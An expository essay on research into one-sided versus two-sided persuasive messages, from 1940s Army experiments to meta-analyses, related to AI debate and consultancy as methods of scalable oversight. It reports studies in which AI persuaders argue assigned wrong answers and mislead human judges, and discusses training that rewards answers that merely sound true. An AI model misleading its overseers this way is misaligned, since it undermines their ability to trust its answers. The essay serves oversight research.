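# One-Sided and Two-Sided Persuasive Messages, and What They Predict About AI Debate

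## Message types, AI debate, and how effects are measured

A one-sided message gives only arguments for the speaker's position, while a two-sided message also brings up arguments against it. Communication researchers have compared the two since the 1940s, mostly to learn whether an advocate should mention the other side at all. Omitting objections gives the audience only reasons to agree. But listeners who already know the objections may find the speaker evasive, and the rest will be unprepared when someone else raises those objections.

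The effect of a two-sided message depends largely on what the speaker does with an objection after raising it, so researchers distinguish two kinds. Here is a short argument for a bus lane, written as a one-sided message and as each kind of two-sided message.

*One-sided message:* The council should put a bus lane on Mill Road. The number 4 bus loses ten minutes there every morning, and a lane would save everyone on board that time.

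*Nonrefutational two-sided message:* The same text, and then: "The lane would take away 40 parking spaces."

A *refutational two-sided message* adds this sentence to the same text: "The lane would take away 40 parking spaces, but the car park behind the library has 60 that stand empty all day."

All three come from one speaker who wants the bus lane. A two-sided message in this sense is still advocacy, and a reader who expects a balanced report will misread most of the research. The variable "sidedness" is whether a message is one-sided or two-sided.

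In *Impact of Refutational Two-Sided Messages on Attitudes Toward Novel Vaccines*, Okuno, Arai and colleagues (2022) built their versions in the same way. In December 2020 they recruited 1,184 people through a Japanese online panel and asked them to imagine that they were about to get the usual influenza injection, a nasal influenza vaccine, or a vaccine against a fictitious severe new disease. Everyone read general information and figures on effectiveness, and the one-sided group read nothing else. The nonrefutational group also read that an estimated 15–30% of recipients have side effects. The refutational group read that sentence and then a reply that most side effects are fairly mild and pass within days, and that serious ones have been very rare. The refutational version is therefore also the longest and most informative. This is hard to avoid in this kind of design, but it means that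 a difference between the groups may not come from sidedness alone.

### Measuring the difference between two messages

One such experiment provides little evidence on its own because it tests a few messages on one group of readers, usually a small one. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that persuaders face, including whether to use a one-sided or two-sided message. The median study had 161 participants. A study would need about 780 to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size they found typical.

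Meta-analysis gets around this by combining many experiments on the same comparison. The analyst converts each result to a common scale, the effect size, and takes an average that gives more weight to more precise studies. The effect size here is r, the correlation between which version readers saw (1 for two-sided, 0 for one-sided) and how strongly they agreed at the end. It ranges from −1 to 1, and is positive if the two-sided readers agreed more, negative if the one-sided readers did, and 0 if the version made no difference. Some studies instead report d, the difference between the two group averages in standard deviations. For groups of equal size, r = d/√(d² + 4), so a d of 0.20 is an r of about .10.

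The effect size r compares two messages with each other, so it can be near zero even when both are highly persuasive. O'Keefe and Hoeken stress this because readers have taken small effect sizes as proof that persuasion does not work.

Few people have a feel for how large an r of .08 is. *A Simple, General Purpose Display of Magnitude of Experimental Effect* (Rosenthal, 1982) describes a way to convert r into percentages, called the binomial effect size display. If 200 readers are split evenly between the two versions and 100 of them end up persuaded, the display puts the share persuaded at .50 + r/2 in one group and .50 − r/2 in the other. With r = .08, those shares are .54 and .46, so 54 of the 100 two-sided readers are persuaded, compared with 46 of the 100 one-sided readers. The difference of eight percentage points equals r.

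Researchers used to square r and report the result as the share of variance explained, which makes most effects look negligible. In Rosenthal's example of psychotherapy, an average r of .32 explains "only 10% of the variance" but corresponds to an increase in the success rate from 34% to 66%. By the same method, an r of .08 explains 0.6% of the variance.

The percentages are hypothetical, though. As Randolph and Edmondson (2005) explain in *Using the Binomial Effect Size Display (BESD)*, the display assumes that half of all participants succeed, whatever happened in the actual study, and critics have complained that lay readers will mistake the output for raw data. If only one reader in ten were persuaded overall, an r of .08 would mean roughly 12.4% against 7.6%, a gap of under five points instead of eight. So 54 against 46 is best read as a translation of r, not a forecast of how many people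 a two-sided message will persuade.

A meta-analysis also reports a range around its average, usually a 95% confidence interval or a 95% prediction interval. The confidence interval covers the plausible values of the average effect, while the prediction interval covers the plausible values of the effect in a new, similar study. More studies estimate the average more precisely and so keep narrowing the confidence interval, but they can't narrow the prediction interval in the same way because the true effect varies from study to study. Confusion about this is widespread even in medicine. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses*, a paper in the BMJ, examined 44 Cochrane reviews and found none that interpreted the pooled result correctly.

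Across 34 comparisons, O'Keefe and Hoeken found that narrative messages persuade slightly better than non-narrative ones, with an average r of .067. The confidence interval runs from .028 to .105, which excludes zero, so the average advantage is probably real. But the prediction interval runs from −.107 to .237, so the next study could well favour the non-narrative message. The two intervals differ even more in width for sidedness. Over 107 studies, the average r is −.002, with a confidence interval from −.035 to .030 and a prediction interval from −.277 to .273. On the binomial display, the average gap is 0.2 percentage points, yet a new experiment could plausibly come out at 64% against 36% in either direction.

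Because the effects vary so widely, researchers look for moderators, which are features of the audience, message or setting that change the size or direction of an effect. Candidates include the audience's education and whether it already favoured or opposed the position. The most obvious candidate is whether the two-sided message is refutational, because those 107 studies include both refutational and nonrefutational versions, and opposite effects could average out to near zero. Still, moderators may not explain much of the variation. Only 15 of the 30 message choices had enough studies for O'Keefe and Hoeken to recalculate the results with one moderator held fixed, and 90 of the 93 prediction intervals they obtained still included both positive and negative values.

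### Persuasion, credibility and accuracy

Nearly everything above concerns persuasiveness, which is how far a message moves its audience toward the position it advocates. Researchers measure it by asking about attitudes, beliefs or intentions, or by observing behavior. Okuno and colleagues, for example, asked participants to rate their willingness to be vaccinated from 1 to 5, before and after everyone read a further message about side effects. For the fictitious disease, willingness fell among people who had read the one-sided version and rose in both two-sided groups. These results show how attitudes changed, but the study could not test whether willingness was the right response to an imaginary vaccine.

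Credibility is the audience's judgment of the speaker or the message. *Credibility*, a chapter in an open textbook, divides it into expertise (whether the speaker knows the subject) and trustworthiness (what motive the speaker has), a division it traces to Aristotle. Credibility often helps persuasion, but a message can make the speaker more credible without persuading the audience. A resident who hears the council admit that the bus lane would remove 40 parking spaces may think the council is honest and oppose the lane more firmly than before.

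Accuracy, a separate measure, is the share of people's final answers that are factually correct. It can be measured only when a question has a known answer, and neither the bus lane question nor most classic persuasion topics have one. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used questions with known answers in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Their participants took a ten-question quiz for money, with two options per question. Some worked alone, and others chatted with a persuader, either a person paid to persuade or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers told the persuader at random to push for the right or the wrong answer.

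Quiz takers working alone got 70.2% of answers right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. With human persuaders, the figures were 78.0% and 62.4%. Claude was more persuasive than the humans in both directions, but it did not raise accuracy on balance. The simple average of its two figures is about 69%, while the average for the human persuaders is 70.2%, the same as for people working alone.

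In the same experiment, some quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident in the correct answer while Claude argued against it, which suggests that they had noticed Claude was wrong. After this happened, the rate at which people followed Claude's lead fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. There was no comparable drop for human persuaders. This analysis was exploratory, and it measured distrust only through behaviour, but the result fits the idea that an advisor's reputation carries over from one message to the next.

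### Debate and consultancy

Accuracy is the outcome that matters to people supervising an AI system that knows more than they do. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) give a medical example in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. A language model has absorbed far more medical research than any clinician, along with much that is outdated or wrong. A group of people without medical training must get sound advice from it without asking a doctor or looking anything up. A procedure that reliably led this group to correct answers might also work where no human expert exists to check the result.

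Debate is one proposal for such a procedure. In the version that Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out in *AI safety via debate*, two AI systems see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge decides who wins. Each system aims only to win. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one side answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the Alaska side objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The Bali side replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge does not need to know about passports beforehand, because each side has a reason to bring up what the other left out. The case for debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where it holds.

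*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy, which has no opposing debater, as the baseline for debate. A single consultant argues for one assigned answer, the judge can question the consultant, and the judge then chooses between that answer and the alternative. The assignment is random, so the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's length allowance so that judges would see as much argument per round as they would from two debaters. The measure for both procedures is judge accuracy, the share of the judge's final answers that are correct. In some experiments, the judge is a weaker AI model.

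Michael and colleagues deliberately made consultancy a harsh baseline, with an advisor who is wrong half the time. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the raters cannot tell a true answer from one that merely sounds true, the training rewards sounding true. Consultancy was designed as the worst case of that problem. Michael and colleagues grant that a model trained in the ordinary way may be right more than half the time, so an advantage of debate over consultancy does not establish an advantage over an ordinary chatbot. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, however, that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in the same position as the judge in consultancy.

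Later experiments have also compared debate with consultancy, but on harder subjects, such as the disputed COVID-19 claims in Rahman, Issaka and colleagues' *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) and the little-known scientific topics in Carro, Mester and colleagues' *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Human judges have mostly been more accurate with debate than with consultancy, while weaker AI judges have shown this advantage less consistently.

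Message research applies most directly to the consultant, a single speaker with one position who can ignore objections, mention them or answer them. It applies less directly to debate, where an opponent picks the strongest objections and then attacks the speaker's answers. The measures also differ. A positive r means that a message moved more people toward its speaker's position, which would benefit a consultant with the wrong answer as much as one with the right answer. It is therefore far from clear that eight decades of research on how one speaker should treat opposing arguments can predict what happens when an opponent presents them.

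## 1945 to 1972: prior attitude, education and known counterarguments

Early in 1945 the US Army had reports that its soldiers expected a quick end to the war and that this optimism was damaging morale. It issued a directive to impress on the troops how much fighting remained. The producers of the Army's orientation programmes had often argued over whether to include opposing arguments when the evidence mostly supported a programme's thesis, and the directive gave researchers a topic for testing this. Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield ran the experiment that April for the War Department's Research Branch and published it in 1949 as a chapter of *Experiments on Mass Communication*. Schramm reprinted the chapter in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (1960).

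Some producers worried that mentioning objections would raise doubts in listeners who had none. Others worried that listeners who already disagreed would silently rehearse their own arguments during a one-sided programme. Hovland and colleagues therefore planned from the start to look separately at men who agreed and men who disagreed with the message.

### Two programmes about the war with Japan

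In both recorded radio programmes, a commentator analysed the Pacific war and concluded that it would last at least two years after victory in Europe. The one-sided version ran for about 15 minutes and covered the distances involved, Japan's stockpiles, the large part of the Japanese army that American troops had not yet met, and the determination of the Japanese people. The two-sided version presented the same material in the same way and added four minutes on American advantages, such as naval superiority, Japan's shipping losses and the chance to concentrate all forces on Japan once Germany fell.

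The commentator brought in these advantages wherever they were relevant and drew the same conclusion, in effect arguing that the war would be long despite them. This makes the version hard to classify, but it is probably closer to nonrefutational than refutational, because the commentator weighed the objections against the difficulties without trying to rebut them one by one.

In the first week of April, eight companies of trainees filled in what they thought was a general War Department survey. One question asked for their best guess of how long the war with Japan would last after victory in Europe. The next week, one randomly chosen platoon from each company heard the one-sided programme at its orientation meeting, another heard the two-sided programme, and a third, the control group, heard neither. The men then answered the question again, on a form presented as a request for their views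 on the programme or, in the control group, on the meetings. The forms were anonymous, but the researchers matched each man's two forms by details such as his date of birth. Many men missed one of the two sessions, which left 214 in each programme group and 197 in the control group.

Both programmes worked about equally well. Severin and Tankard (1979) report in *Communications Theories* that the share of men who expected the war to last more than a year and a half rose from 37% to 59% among those who heard the one-sided programme and from 38% to 59% among those who heard the two-sided one. In the control group, it fell from 36% to 34%. The effect size r for sidedness would be very close to zero here.

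The subgroups looked very different. For each one, Hovland and colleagues calculated a net effect by taking the percentage of men who lengthened their estimate by at least half a year and subtracting the percentage who shortened it by at least that much. They then subtracted the same difference for the control group. They counted a man as favourable to the message if he had already expected at least two more years of war, since two years was the commentator's minimum.

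| Audience | One-sided | Two-sided | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected a short war | 36% | 48% | +12 |
| Expected a long war | 52% | 23% | −29 |
| Did not finish high school | 46% | 31% | −15 |
| Finished high school | 35% | 49% | +14 |
| Did not finish, expected a short war | 44% | 51% | +7 |
| Did not finish, expected a long war | 64% | −3% | −67 |
| Finished, expected a short war | 30% | 44% | +14 |
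| Finished, expected a long war | 39% | 54% | +15 |

The first two rows fit the producers' worries. The two-sided programme did better with men who disagreed and worse with men who agreed. The two differences cancelled out in the full sample because about three men disagreed for every one who agreed.

In the last four rows, which divide the men by both education and prior attitude, the two-sided programme did better in three of the four groups, including high school graduates who already agreed. The one-sided programme did better only among men who had not finished high school and already expected a long war. About a quarter of the sample expected a long war and about half had not finished high school, so if the two traits were unrelated, fewer than 30 such men heard each programme. Hovland and colleagues warned that results for such small groups are unstable, but they put the probability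 of so large a difference arising by chance at less than 1 in 100. That figure is probably too low, because the calculation treats each man as a separate case, although the researchers assigned whole platoons, and because it concerns the most extreme of several subgroups.

### The missing argument about Russia

The men rated the two-sided programme lower than the one-sided version on its coverage of the facts, although Hovland and colleagues had expected it to seem more impartial and authoritative. The net share who thought the programme had done a good job of giving the facts was 54% for the two-sided version and 61% for the one-sided version. The net share who thought it had taken all the important facts into account was 42% and 48%, respectively.

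The likely reason was that neither programme mentioned the Soviet Union, which might join the war against Japan. The researchers knew about this omission, since the programmes could take no position on Russian help, but they had not expected it to matter more in one version than in the other. Less than a week before the men heard the programmes, the Soviet government announced that it would not renew its non-aggression pact with Japan. When the second form asked which important topics the programme had left out, 23% of the men who heard the two-sided version wrote in Russian help, compared with 13% of those who heard the one-sided version.

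The researchers then looked at the men most likely to notice the gap, those who expected a short war and were counting on a great deal of help from Russia. Of these, 37% thought the two-sided programme gave the facts well, compared with 53% for the one-sided programme. Among men who also expected a short war but were not counting on Russia, the two-sided programme did slightly better, at 61% to 56%. Its advantage in changing opinions was also smaller among the men counting on Russia, at 7 points compared with 16 among the others.

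The ratings are better evidence than the opinion changes, because with 66 to 86 men in each group, a gap between 7 and 16 points could easily be chance. The researchers came up with their explanation only after seeing the surprising ratings, but an earlier trial supports it. In March, before Russian help had become such prominent news, 347 infantrymen heard the same programmes and rated the two-sided version as more complete.

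Hovland and colleagues concluded that listeners accept an openly one-sided talk as the case for one view and don't fault it for leaving out the other side. Once a speaker starts covering the other side, listeners expect the coverage to be complete, and those who know an important opposing argument will notice if it is missing. For people who already know the opposing case, this explanation predicts that a two-sided message will help only if it includes the arguments they know, and that a partial one may persuade them less than a one-sided message would.

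### How the results became a rule

The researchers found that presenting both sides worked better with men who initially disagreed and with better-educated men, while presenting one side worked better with men who already agreed and with poorly educated men. They also found that the two-sided programme was least effective with poorly educated men who already agreed.

Early summaries reported how schooling and initial opinion interacted. The Social Science Research Council's June 1949 announcement of the book said that including the other side worked better for men of greater intellectual ability "regardless of initial position". Cohen (1964), in *The Communication*, likewise limited the one-sided advantage to less-educated men who were already convinced. Severin and Tankard's textbook instead presents the results by opinion and by schooling in separate tables, and draws a separate lesson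 from each.

Presenting both sides to anyone who is opposed or educated, and one side to everyone else, matches the Army results. But a speaker who treats opinion and education as two independent rules gets contradictory advice for two of the four possible audiences. Under those rules, an educated supporter should hear one side because of their opinion but both sides because of their education. A less-educated opponent should hear both sides because of their opinion but one side because of their education. In the Army data, both of these groups responded better to the two-sided programme.

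Why education should matter is also unclear. Cohen argues that less-educated men had less practice thinking critically and would be impressed by a strong one-sided case without thinking of objections, while better-educated men would take a speaker more seriously for considering everything. On this view, a one-sided message should work least well on educated listeners who already know the opposing case.

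Schooling may also have been a proxy for knowledge. The Army's studies of its orientation films included a short factual quiz about the war. Lowery and De Fleur report in *Milestones in Mass Communication Research* that among soldiers who had not seen the film, 21.1% of those with only a grade-school education answered every question correctly, compared with 41.8% of college men. Better-educated soldiers may therefore have known more of the American advantages before the commentator mentioned any. Hovland and colleagues similarly thought a two-sided message would be especially likely to backfire with poorly educated supporters if these men had never heard or considered the other side's strong points. But they did not break down their results by how many of those points each man already knew, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of knowledge from that of reasoning skill.

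### What happens when another speaker replies

All the soldiers gave their second opinion straight after the programme, before hearing any reply to it. Lumsdaine and Irving Janis added a reply in an experiment published in 1953. They played high school students one of two versions of a recorded radio programme arguing that the Soviet Union would be unable to produce atomic bombs in quantity for at least five years. The one-sided version gave only supporting arguments, for example that Soviet scientists had not yet discovered all the crucial secrets and that the country lacked the industry to make many bombs. The two-sided version gave the same arguments but also discussed the main points against them, such as the Soviet Union's many first-rate atomic scientists and the rapid recovery of its industry since the war.

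A week later, half of the students in each group heard a different speaker argue that the Soviet Union had probably already developed the bomb and would be producing large numbers within two years. The researchers measured opinions mainly by asking the students how long it would be before the Russians were "really producing large numbers of atomic bombs". They had asked the same question some weeks before the first programme.

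Among students who heard no reply, the two versions changed opinions about equally, as in the Army experiment. Among those who heard the second speaker's reply, the two-sided version produced more lasting change, a difference that a test ending after the first speaker would have missed.

In 1953, Hovland, Janis and Harold Kelley combined the two experiments into a new version of the rule. *Self-perception and the one- and two-sided argument* (Billinghurst, 1977) quotes it. Under this rule, a two-sided message is more effective if the audience disagrees at the start or will later hear the other side, and a one-sided message is more effective only if the audience agrees at the start and will not hear the other side. The new version no longer includes education. Their explanation was that listeners to the two-sided message had already reached the speaker's conclusion with the opposing arguments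 in view, so they had a basis for discounting those arguments when they heard them again.

Listeners who already know the opposing case have part of this protection before the speaker begins, because the reply will not surprise them. They still lack a reason to hold the speaker's conclusion in spite of the reply, and a two-sided message can provide one. If this explanation is right, they should gain from the two-sided version, though perhaps less than listeners hearing the objections for the first time.

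Cohen mentions another possible explanation, suggested by Leon Festinger's comments on group influence. A two-sided programme makes a topic sound controversial, so students who heard it may have spent the week discussing it with friends. Their resistance would then have come partly from views they now shared with a group, not just from what the speaker had said. The experiment also does not show how those students would have coped with a wholly unfamiliar attack, because the reply mostly elaborated objections that the two-sided version had raised, with some new material.

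### Inoculation

William McGuire, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, took up that question with an analogy from medicine. Someone raised in a germ-free environment looks healthy but has no defences, and a weakened dose of a virus can stimulate them. McGuire thought some beliefs are similarly undefended. People tend to avoid arguments against what they believe, and nobody attacks a truism such as "Everyone should brush his teeth after every meal if at all possible". People who hold such beliefs are therefore very confident, but their minds are very easy to change. More reasons for the belief will not protect them, because they see no need for any. Hearing an objection together with its refutation shows them that the belief can be attacked and gives them a motive to defend it.

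*The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961) tested this on 168 students, using four truisms about health. The students believed they were taking a test of analytic thinking, for which they read passages of about 600 words and underlined the crucial clause in each paragraph. Some passages, called "supportive defences", gave two arguments for a truism. Others, called "refutational defences", raised two objections to it and rebutted them in detail. For the belief that everyone should see a doctor once a year, a supportive passage argued that check-ups catch illness early, and a refutational one rebutted the objection that check-ups would swamp medical facilities. Students could also be given an attack on the belief, which used either the objections they had just seen refuted or a different pair.

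The averages below are for students who read the defence before the attack, on a scale where 15 means complete agreement with the truism.

| Defence | No attack | Attack with the refuted objections | Attack with new objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.44 | – | 9.94 |
| Supportive only | 13.48 | – | 10.54 |
| Refutational only | 11.30 | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 12.62 | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Without an attack, only the supportive defence significantly strengthened the belief, although students already accepted the truisms so fully that there was little room for improvement. After an attack, the supportive defence was of almost no use. The refutational defence did not strengthen the belief at first, but it protected students almost completely against the objections it had refuted.

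The refutational defence on its own failed completely against new objections, which is a problem for the vaccination analogy. A defence that works only against objections people have already seen answered is closer to memorising the answers. McGuire's explanation was that students need time to build up their defences after discovering that a belief is vulnerable. The 1961 experiment took place in one two-hour session, but in two earlier experiments the attack came two days or a week after the defence, and a refutational defence protected people against new objections too. Combining the two defences produced results that fit this explanation, since the combination gave students supporting arguments immediately and protected them nearly as well against new objections as against refuted ones. But McGuire proposed the explanation after the results were in, and presented it as a hypothesis for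 later work.

The combined defence is the nearest equivalent to a refutational two-sided message, because it includes supporting arguments as well as refutations. McGuire likewise compared it to Lumsdaine and Janis's two-sided programme. His results suggest that refutation is what protects the audience's beliefs when an opponent uses objections the speaker has already answered, while supporting arguments matter more when the opponent raises new ones.

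Inoculation theory makes the distinctive prediction that raising and answering objections should have less of an advantage when people already know the opposing case. McGuire expected that on an openly controversial issue, people would know their belief was open to attack and would be ready to use supporting arguments alone. They might even avoid refutations, which would remind them how strong the objections are.

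Billinghurst's experiment suggests that two-sided messages build more resistance than one-sided ones even when the topic is not a truism. The participants were 160 first-year college women. Those in the experimental groups read or wrote a one-sided or two-sided essay that went against their own opinion. The two-sided essays changed their attitudes more and left them more resistant to a later attack. Because all of these students initially disagreed with the essay, the result is little evidence of how to protect a controversial belief that people already hold.

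### Objections the audience already knows

The Army results suggested that the effect of an objection depends on whether the audience has heard it before, and by the mid-1950s other researchers were examining this directly. Cohen describes 1955 work by Donald Thistlethwaite and Joseph Kamenetzky in which facts supporting the other side reduced attitude change when listeners had not known them, but leaving out well-known facts also made a speaker less persuasive. The Army's two-sided programme may have made both mistakes, by telling some men about American advantages they had never considered and by failing to mention the Russian help that others were counting on.

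Weston's 1967 doctoral thesis, *Argumentative Message Structure and Prior Familiarity as Predictors of Source Credibility*, controlled what the audience knew. In a first session, 240 undergraduates read arguments that turned them against a position and familiarized them with particular objections to it. A week later they read a message defending that position. It either gave only supporting arguments or also rebutted objections, and it covered fewer issues than the first session, the same number or more. Rebutting objections changed attitudes more than ignoring them, as long as the students already knew the objections. Adding unfamiliar objections reduced the effect, even though the message rebutted them too. Weston proposed that messages to opponents should still present both sides, as usually advised, but leave out opposing arguments the audience has not heard.

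Weston had also expected that students who knew the objections would think less of a speaker who ignored them, and that this loss of credibility would explain the difference in persuasion. The data did not support this explanation. Students rated the speaker about equally trustworthy and qualified whichever version they read, and adjusting for these ratings left the effects on attitude unchanged.

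Godwin Chu had proposed a related explanation in *Prior Familiarity, Perceived Bias, and One-Sided Versus Two-Sided Communications* (1967): listeners who know the issue can see what a one-sided speaker has left out, so they judge the message biased and discount it. In *Persuasiveness of One- and Two-Sided Communications as a Function of Awareness There Are Two Sides* (1970), Russell Jones and Jack Brehm reported that a one-sided message was less persuasive when people were aware that a second side existed. They argued that listeners need not know any particular objection, and attributed the effect to reactance, the resistance people feel when someone seems to be taking away their freedom to choose.

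Both explanations predict that a one-sided message will do badly with listeners who already know the opposing case, but they differ on the remedy. If the problem is perceived bias, the speaker has to address the objections these listeners know, but if it is reactance, simply acknowledging that there is something to be said for the other side might be enough. Weston's null result for credibility is some evidence against the perceived-bias explanation, at least when the audience knows nothing about the speaker beyond the message.

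*Counterargument availability and the effects of message structure on persuasion*, by Glen Hass and Darwyn Linder (1972), reports the most careful test of known objections. In their first experiment, they tried to persuade 84 undergraduates who had been warned what was coming. They expected a message that acknowledged counterarguments early on to do better with this audience, but it did significantly worse. They found the same reversal in a second experiment, with 134 participants, and traced it to the passage meant to acknowledge the counterarguments. The passage had also tried to refute them, and the refutation was inadequate.

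For their third experiment, Hass and Linder chose an issue that was new to all 150 participants, so that they could control who knew the counterarguments. They gave some participants counterarguments beforehand and gave others none. Among participants who had received counterarguments, the message was most persuasive when it acknowledged them at the beginning, rather than at the end or not at all. Among participants who had received none, acknowledging the counterarguments at the beginning was least persuasive.

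Their explanation concerns what listeners do during the message. Someone with an objection in mind is likely to keep arguing silently until the speaker deals with it, so acknowledging it early leaves more attention for the speaker's case. Other listeners have nothing to argue with until the speaker raises an objection. This implies that raising the opposing case early will help with listeners who already know it, whether the speaker refutes it well or simply admits it. A poor refutation may be worse than either, because it prompts these listeners to defend an argument they already had.

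In the bus lane example, a resident worried about parking might accept that the lane will remove 40 spaces and be reassured by the 60 empty ones behind the library. If the speaker instead says drivers can always cycle, the resident is likely to start listing people who can't. A neighbour who had never thought about parking would have been easier to persuade if the speaker hadn't mentioned it.

Hass and Linder's finding seems to conflict with inoculation, which recommends mentioning objections to the very people who have never heard them. The two are compatible if they concern different moments. Hass and Linder measured how far a message persuaded people when they received it, while McGuire studied how well a belief survived an attack. Mentioning an unfamiliar objection can make a message less persuasive at first and still protect the remaining agreement from later attacks. The choice to mention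 it then depends on whether the audience will hear from the other side, much as Hovland, Janis and Kelley had argued.

By 1972, the objections listeners already knew looked like a better guide than their schooling to whether a message should be one-sided or two-sided. They are also harder to use as a guide, because a speaker can often guess whether an audience is friendly or educated but can rarely tell which objections each listener has in mind. An AI consultant can learn some of them from a judge's questions. A consultant assigned the wrong answer may still have no adequate reply, and Hass and Linder's results suggest that a weak reply would make a judge who already knew the objection harder to mislead.

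## The first meta-analyses: refuting objections against merely mentioning them

By the 1970s, experiments on sidedness had produced conflicting results, as had most research on persuasion. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo wrote in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986) that nearly every variable psychologists had tested increased persuasion in some studies, reduced it in others and made no difference in the rest. Even expert speakers were sometimes more persuasive than non-experts, sometimes equally persuasive and sometimes less. Petty and Cacioppo proposed a theory to predict when each result would occur.

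In 1987, Sally Jackson and Mike Allen presented a meta-analysis at a communication conference in Montreal. Averaged across studies, refutational two-sided messages were the most persuasive, followed by one-sided messages and then nonrefutational two-sided messages. In *Meta-analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one-sided and two-sided messages* (1991), Allen then used the accumulated studies to choose between two predictions about prior attitude.

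### Two predictions about the audience

The first prediction came from Petty and Cacioppo's theory, the elaboration likelihood model. "Elaboration" means thinking carefully about the merits of an issue and relating the speaker's arguments to what one already knows. How much people do this depends on whether they want to and whether they can. Suppose the Treasury Secretary proposes a tax increase. One listener goes to the library, consults tax attorneys and recalculates his own taxes. Another accepts the plan because the Secretary seems credible, or rejects it because any tax increase is unacceptable. Petty and Cacioppo call the first way of forming an opinion the central route and the second the peripheral route, and they place most real cases somewhere between the two. Opinions formed by the central route should last longer, predict behaviour better and be more resistant to later counterarguments.

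Someone who thinks hard about a message may still not think about it fairly. In the model, a listener's thoughts can depend on the quality of the arguments or on the attitude the listener started with. Either way, opinion tends to move toward the speaker when most of those thoughts are favourable and away when most are unfavourable.

Allen took the model to imply that an audience's prior attitude would determine which kind of message works. The bus lane illustrates the likely reasoning. Supporters who hear only the case for the lane will mostly have agreeing thoughts, and mentioning lost parking gives them something to worry about. Opponents will think about parking whether or not the speaker mentions it, but a speaker who does has a chance to change those thoughts. On this reading, supporters should respond better to one-sided messages and opponents to two-sided ones, which is the old Army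 rule without its second half about education.

The second prediction came from the discounting hypothesis, which holds that people discount what speakers say if they suspect them of saying it only to win. A speaker who brings up the other side gives people less reason to suspect this, so two-sided messages should persuade better whatever the audience thought beforehand. Chu's 1967 explanation was similar but narrower, because it applied only to listeners who knew the issue well enough to notice what a one-sided speaker had left out.

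The theories behind these conflicting predictions can be compatible. None of the model's seven postulates mentions sidedness. Under the third, a variable can affect attitudes by serving as an argument, by serving as a simple cue, or by changing how much or in what direction people think. Petty and Cacioppo's examples of the peripheral route include a listener who finds a speaker credible, and so accepts the message, because the speaker seems to be arguing against his own interests. This is very close to the discounting hypothesis. A two-sided advantage with every audience would therefore count against the prediction Allen derived, but the model could still explain it by treating the admission of objections as a cue. The model would then also predict that the cue matters most to people who are unwilling or unable to weigh the arguments.

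### Twenty-six studies

Allen combined 26 studies with 7,547 participants. The average r was .041, a slight advantage for two-sided messages, but the results varied too much for him to treat them as estimates of a single effect.

His standard for "too much" was the 75% test, a rule of thumb from the psychologists John Hunter and Frank Schmidt. Even if sidedness had exactly the same true effect everywhere, studies would get different results because each one tests a limited number of people. The variance to expect from this sampling error is approximately

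(1 − r̄²)² / (N̄ − 1),

where r̄ is the average effect and N̄ the average number of participants. Allen's studies had 290 participants on average, so the formula gives .0034, which is a standard deviation of .059. If all 26 had been of that size and shared a true effect of .041, about 95% of their results would have fallen between −.07 and .16.

The analyst then divides the variance expected from sampling error by the variance observed across the studies. If the ratio is at least 75%, the analyst treats the studies as measuring one effect and attributes the rest of the variance to problems such as unreliable questionnaires. If it is lower, the analyst sorts the studies into groups to look for a moderator. A successful sorting produces groups with different averages and more consistent results within each.

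Allen sorted the studies by message type and by the audience's prior attitude. The last column below uses the binomial effect size display to convert each average effect into the shares of people persuaded.

| Studies | Average r | Persuaded by two-sided / one-sided message |
|---|---|---|
| All (26 studies) | .041 | 52% / 48% |
| Refutational (19 studies) | .076 | 54% / 46% |
| Nonrefutational (6 studies) | −.060 | 47% / 53% |
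| Favourable audiences | .002 | 50% / 50% |
| Opposed audiences | .082 | 54% / 46% |

The results differed by message type in the way Jackson and Allen had reported in 1987. The overall average of .041 therefore means little, because it depends on which kind of two-sided message researchers happened to write more often. The averages for refutational and nonrefutational messages combine to about .041 only if roughly a quarter of the participants were in nonrefutational studies. If half of them had been, the overall average would have been .008, and a reader might have concluded that sidedness makes no difference.

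The nonrefutational result is less secure than the refutational one. It rests on six studies with about 1,900 people, a quarter of the participants. Allowing only for chance differences between people, the 95% confidence interval would be about −.10 to −.02, which excludes zero. But six studies contain few messages, and an unanswered objection can be trivial or devastating. If those studies happened to use strong objections, their average would be lower than the average for nonrefutational messages in general.

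Allen concluded that the findings supported the discounting hypothesis. The refutational result fits it, but the nonrefutational result is harder to reconcile with it. A speaker who admits a problem without answering it is at least as candid as one who answers it, and should arouse no more suspicion than one who never mentions it. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that candour helps persuasion but the unanswered objection hurts it more. That may well be true, but then suspicion of the speaker can't explain the results alone, because the objection itself must also sway the audience.

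Allen described the practical benefit of refuting objections as a 20% improvement. On the binomial display, an r of .076 means that the refutational message persuades 53.8% of people and the one-sided message persuades 46.2%. The first figure is about 16% larger than the second, and a 20% improvement would require an r of .091. The gap of 7.6 percentage points is probably less misleading than the relative improvement, which depends heavily on how many people the messages persuade overall. The same r would mean a 59% improvement if only a tenth of the audience were persuaded, and a 5% improvement if nine tenths were.

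### Prior attitude reconsidered

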